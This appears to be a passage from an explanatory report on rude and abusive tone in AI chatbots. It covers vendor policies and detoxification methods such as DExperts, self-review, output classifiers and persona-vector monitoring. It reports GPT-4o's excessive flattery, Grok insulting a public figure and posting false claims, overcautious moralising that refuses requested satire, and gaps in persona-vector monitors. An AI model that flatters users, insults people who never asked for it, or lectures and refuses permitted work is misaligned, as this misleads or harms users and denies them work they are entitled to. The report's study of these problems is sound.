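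| Harmful request (Anthropic) | 3.66%, or 1.46% on Claude.ai | Replies that helped with harm of any kind | With other Claude models in the same test |
| Difficult conversation (OpenAI) | Scores that don't represent normal use | Replies that break OpenAI's policies | With other OpenAI models in the same test |
| Toxic message (*Toxicity Red-Teaming*) | Up to 14.64% of replies | Hateful replies | Between its five models and their languages |
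| Assigned persona (*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*) | Above the human level for Gemini models | Posts with a toxicity score above 0.6 | With the people imitated |

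## What reduces abusive tone, and what does it cost?

Developers can make abusive replies rarer by training a model to follow written rules, and by intervening while it writes a reply or just after. These methods can slow a model down, make its writing clumsier or stop it from telling harmless jokes. Researchers usually check for damage with multiple-choice exams, which don't measure wit.

### What the developers allow

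OpenAI and Anthropic both let a user ask for rudeness, but treat an insult nobody asked for as a failure. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the hard rules, which cover topics such as weapons and child abuse. The rule against swearing is a guideline, the lowest rank, and context alone can override it. For example, a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may swear even if the user never mentioned swearing.

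The rule against abuse is also a default that users can change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should generally roast a user who asks for it. Otherwise, the Spec calls for a respectful tone, even towards a hostile user. OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover topics such as teenagers and false premises, not insults.

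Under the Spec, instructions in quoted text have no authority. If a user pasted in the baking thread and asked why the loaf was flat, the model would not have permission to insult the poster even if one of the regulars had written "somebody roast this guy". The model's own earlier messages have no authority either, so having already given a sarcastic reply doesn't justify giving another.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. Users can ask Claude for profanity or harsh feedback. Operators can give it a persona and change its defaults, such as by allowing violence in fiction, but Claude should ignore instructions to demean users in ways they would not want. An operator could therefore offer a sarcastic baking coach to people who enjoy sarcasm, but could not have a customer-service bot mock people who ask for a refund.

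Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, described Claude's default tone in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She said Claude may tell people things that are hard to hear, but "It shouldn't be harsh and mean."

xAI's public rules on tone are mainly its system prompts. The old instructions that returned by accident in July 2025 told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, whether or not anyone had asked for rudeness. Prompts are also working instructions rather than a statement of policy, so readers have to infer what xAI considers a mistake. Grok's vulgar posts of March 2026 suggest that it allowed requested roasts in practice.

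The table applies the three sets of rules to a sarcastic reply. Some entries are interpretations, because none of the companies discusses sourdough.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Grok's restored instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a roast of their own loaf | Generally allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A user asks for a satirical column about bread snobs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
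| A user asks a civil question in a thread full of jeering | Failure | Failure | Encouraged |
| A user asks a civil question with no quarrel in sight | Failure | Failure | Probably a failure, since the post is civil |

A roast of someone other than the user is harder to judge. In OpenAI's example, the user wants to be the target and has therefore agreed to it. Anthropic tells Claude to consider the interests of others affected by a conversation, which can allow a joke about a politician but gives a reason to refuse one about a classmate.

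### Why a written rule is not enough

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025), which studies this problem, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or the right behaviour for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. It also writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do. The company reports that newer models comply better, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules.

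Constitutional AI, which Surana and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, is one way to train a model on a written list of principles. The model criticises its own answers according to the principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. They then train it further, using a model's judgements in place of people's. This needs much less human labour, but problems the model fails to recognise can affect the training data.

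Strict rules can also have side effects. Anthropic's example is training Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings. Claude might learn from this that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way in other situations. Training a model to refuse every joke at anyone's expense could have a similar effect, although nobody seems to have tested this.

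### Changing the next word

Developers can also leave a model's parameters alone and change its word probabilities as it writes. Surana and colleagues tested a method of this kind called DExperts, which dates from 2021. It uses two helper models, an "expert" fine-tuned on civil comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. The new probability of each possible next token is proportional to

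original probability × (expert probability ÷ anti-expert probability)^α

where α sets the strength. Surana and colleagues used 1.5.

Suppose a model has written "You killed the yeast, you" and has only two possible next words, "idiot" and "see". The original model gives "idiot" a probability of 30%, the expert gives it 2% and the anti-expert 40%. The formula multiplies the 30% by (2%/40%)^1.5, or about 0.011, and more than doubles the weight of "see". After rescaling the two weights to total 100%, the probability of "idiot" is about 0.2%.

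This filter stopped all of GPT-2's toxic continuations on ordinary web prompts but let through some of the veiled hate in ToxiGen. Surana and colleagues think this is because the anti-expert was trained mainly on openly toxic comments, with too little implicit hatred among them. The same weakness would apply to implied insults. In the sarcastic "Thank you so much for sharing this masterpiece," the formula would leave "masterpiece" alone because the word is hardly more common in toxic comments than in civil ones.

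The filter also increased GPT-2's average time per continuation tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 seconds. Running three models of the same size instead of one should take only about three times as long, so a better implementation could probably eliminate much of the slowdown.

On the ToxiGen prompts, the average time rose to 3.2 seconds. Longer text could explain most of the increase, because Surana and colleagues raised the maximum length from 20 tokens to 30 and the method does the same calculations for every token. They interpreted the increase as a sign that the method worked less well on harder prompts.

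The effect on fluency is less clear. To make the text more natural, the researchers reduced α from 2. They also added a penalty for repetition. They call the resulting quality acceptable but didn't report a measure of it.

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, tried something lighter. They trained a small three-layer model on a safety dataset of about 262,000 examples, and blended its internal activity into the last layer of a larger model:

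blended activity = 0.1 × small model's activity + 0.9 × large model's activity

Before blending, they converted the small model's activity into a form that suited the larger one. Without this conversion, toxicity rose in three of the four models they tested, all 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table shows the results with the conversion, on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic text. Higher perplexity can mean less fluent text.

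| Version of Llama 2 | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored chat | 41.59 | 41.07 | 4.62 | 4.65 |
| GTL-Delta | 39.15 | 38.56 | 5.64 | 6.18 |
| Medicine | 46.18 | 46.17 | 5.20 | 5.16 |
| Finance | 41.87 | 38.59 | 7.05 | 7.39 |

Only the finance model improved noticeably. Tian and colleagues argue that the output improved more than the scores reflect, and give two examples. One prompt was a sentence about Eastwood and Hollywood celebrities, and the other was a fragment containing an insult. The treated model completed both with "up the upcoming re-election". This is polite but makes no sense after the second prompt, and such failures can go unnoticed in average perplexity scores.

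### Having the model review itself

In the self-review method of Zhang and colleagues, the model first lists the words in its own output that most often signal toxicity. As it writes new text, it checks each word against the list. If a listed word appears, the model checks whether the whole sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the pairs of original and rewritten sentences. These slow steps all happen before the model goes into use, so the finished model needs no extra checks and runs at its usual speed.

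This training made toxic outputs rarer without lowering the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct went from 47.5% to 47.6%, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct went from 60.5% to 63.2%.

Perplexity rose in three of the four models, from 1.85 to 4.44 in Llama 3.1. The increase may not be a loss, since 1.85 is very low and may reflect repetitive text. But the rewriting did lose some meaning. On sentences from ParaDetox, an existing set of polite rewrites, the model's versions scored 0.79 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.93 for the set's own versions. Zhang and colleagues chose to rewrite whole sentences because the results read more naturally.

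The word list works poorly on implied insults. A model checks a sentence only after it has written a listed word, so sarcastic thanks for a flat loaf would normally go unchecked. A longer list would catch more but also trigger more unnecessary checks. The researchers found that 50 entries gave the best balance between toxicity and computing time.

### Checking the reply before the user sees it

An output classifier is a separate model that scores a finished reply for abusive tone and blocks it if the score is too high. Replies that pass reach the user unchanged. The main drawback is that it also blocks some harmless replies, and a stricter cutoff blocks more of them.

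A hypothetical service sends a million replies a day, 100 of them abusive. A strict cutoff might catch 90 of the abusive replies and block 1,000 harmless ones, while a looser cutoff might catch 60 and block 50 harmless ones. Real classifiers involve the same choice. The strict cutoff might suit an app for children, and the looser one a tool for comedy writers. The harmless replies that get blocked may also come disproportionately from some groups of users, since classifiers tend to over-flag certain dialects.

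Word lists make cruder mistakes. Surana and colleagues point out that blocking "kill" would prevent a medical chatbot from discussing how to kill cancer cells. A classifier that reads the whole sentence should make fewer of these mistakes, but it can't run until the sentence is complete. A chatbot that shows its answer word by word must therefore either delay some text or delete an insult that the user may already have read.

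### Persona vectors

A method from 2025 works on a model's character instead of individual words. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. A developer supplies the name of a trait and a short description of it, and the rest is automatic:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that encourages sneering and one that encourages consideration. It also writes questions to ask and instructions for scoring the answers.
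2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge discards answers that don't show the intended behaviour.
3. The researchers average the internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

If both sets of answers are about bread, the activity related to bread mostly cancels out. What remains should mainly reflect the difference in character.

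The main experiments covered evil, sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and making up facts, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tried the method on other traits, including impoliteness and humour, but most of the detailed results are only indirect evidence for using it on tone.

#### Monitoring a conversation and checking training data

To monitor a model, the researchers measured how far its activity lay along the vector (the projection) at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The projection correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the trait appeared in the answer. Much of this correlation came from large differences between system prompts that encouraged a trait and ones that discouraged it, and the correlation was weaker among similar prompts. A monitor like this might therefore detect that an operator had assigned a rude persona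 but miss a slightly rude tone after a long conversation.

The same vectors can flag training data before anyone uses it. The researchers compared the answers in a dataset with the answers the model would have given to the same questions:

projection difference = average projection of the training answers − average projection of the model's own answers

If the answers in a baking dataset average 4 on a sneering vector and the model's own answers to the same questions average 1, the difference is 3, and training on the dataset would probably make the model sneer more. Subtracting the model's own score corrects for questions that raise the projection by themselves. For example, a request for a villain's speech would raise it even if the training answer were no nastier than what the model already writes.

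This measure predicted which datasets would change a model's character, and it also worked on individual examples. In a large log of real chats, it found harmful examples that a language model judge had not flagged. The check is slower than an ordinary toxicity filter because the model has to generate its own answer to every question in the dataset.

#### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues found that when fine-tuning changed a trait, the model's activity had usually moved along that trait's vector, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Subtracting the vector while the model was writing reduced the trait, but stronger steering also lowered the model's MMLU score.

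Their alternative was to add the unwanted vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which they compare to a vaccine. This could help if, as Wang and colleagues suggest, a model often fits bad data by strengthening a character it can already play. If the added vector supplies that character during training, strengthening it further does little to improve the model's fit to the data. Removing the vector should then remove most of the bad character.

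In the experiments, this preventative steering limited the change in character with little or no loss on MMLU. Steering at one layer did not always work on datasets designed to teach the trait, but steering at every layer worked better. The method is also useful earlier than the repairs tried on misaligned models, which start after the damage is done.

A developer still has to know which trait to prevent. Someone who guarded only against evil could end up with a model that was well-meaning but sarcastic. Li and colleagues found that features often overlap. If the vectors for mockery and humour do, suppressing the first could weaken the second. MMLU would not measure this loss, since it doesn't test humour.

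Other methods act on individual neurons. One of these, AurA, cited by Surana and colleagues, turns down the neurons that best distinguish toxic text from other text. It reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 2.2 and raised perplexity by only 0.72.

### Satire, villains and blandness

A model can become less toxic by writing gentler jokes or by refusing to write jokes at all. None of the detoxification experiments above tested whether the treated model could still write a good roast or a convincing villain. The best evidence that reducing toxicity weakens this kind of writing is still indirect, since safety training is only one possible reason for the unconvincing villains in Yi and colleagues' study.

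Filtering hostile text out of pretraining has a related cost, since a model that has read less abuse is worse at recognising it.

OpenAI also counts moralising as a failure. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model breaks the rules by first demanding an ethical justification. A model that prefaced a requested satire with a paragraph on kindness would make the same mistake. Anthropic likewise describes moralising as disrespectful, and tells Claude that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

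Researchers could measure this loss fairly simply by asking a model for roasts, parodies and hostile dialogue before and after detoxification, then having readers compare the results without knowing which was which. They would need to record refusals and lectures separately from weak jokes. A reduction in toxicity from 40% to 20% would be less impressive if the model now answered half of the requests for satire with advice on communicating respectfully.

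### Should chatbots be allowed to be rude?

The main argument for a permissive tone is that adults can decide what they want to read. Satire needs targets, and gentle encouragement is little use to a writer who has asked for a savage review of a draft. OpenAI also argues that training models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society would give it the power to decide moral questions for a very large number of people.

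This argument is strongest when the person asking is also the target. It doesn't apply to Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss minister whom Grok insulted in public at a stranger's request. She had not agreed to be insulted, and her objection is not paternalistic. A taste for rude jokes also doesn't justify false claims about the people who died at Hillsborough, which would have been just as false if worded politely.

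Allowing sarcasm also makes failures harder to spot. Any sarcastic reply is clearly a fault if the chatbot isn't allowed to be sarcastic, but once it is allowed to joke, somebody has to decide whether the user invited the joke, and companies will be tempted to decide in their own favor. Chatbots that roast users also often can't distinguish adults from 14-year-olds. OpenAI has separate rules for users under 18, but they help only when the system has or can estimate the user's age.

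The better policy is probably to allow rudeness when its target has asked for it, allow satire of public figures within the limits of truth, and require a clear request before insulting anyone else. A hostile thread should not count as a request. This policy would permit the roast of the flat loaf and most comic fiction, and rule out much of what Grok posted in July 2025.

### Ending the conversation

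In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps. The feature was for extreme cases, when a user persisted with abuse or harmful requests after Claude had tried several times to redirect the conversation. Claude was not supposed to leave if someone might be in danger. The user could start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

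Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it was unsure whether its models have welfare that matters morally, a question it also discusses in the constitution. In November 2026 it added a rule banning users from sustained cruelty to its models.

Neither measure is evidence about Claude's own tone. The rule restricts what people may write to the model, and a company could adopt it whether the model retaliated often or never. The ability to leave the conversation gives Claude an alternative to answering, but it doesn't show what Claude would have written if it had stayed.

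Ending chats could still reduce the number of insults users receive. Suppose a model replies abusively to one in 1,000 hostile messages, and 10,000 users would each send 50 of them. If no chat is cut short, users will receive about 500 abusive replies. If the model ends each chat after five hostile messages, they will receive about 50, although the model is as likely as before to reply abusively to any one message. Microsoft's limit of five turns on Bing's chatbot in 2023 would have had a similar effect. To learn about the model's tone, researchers would have to switch the feature off and read the replies.
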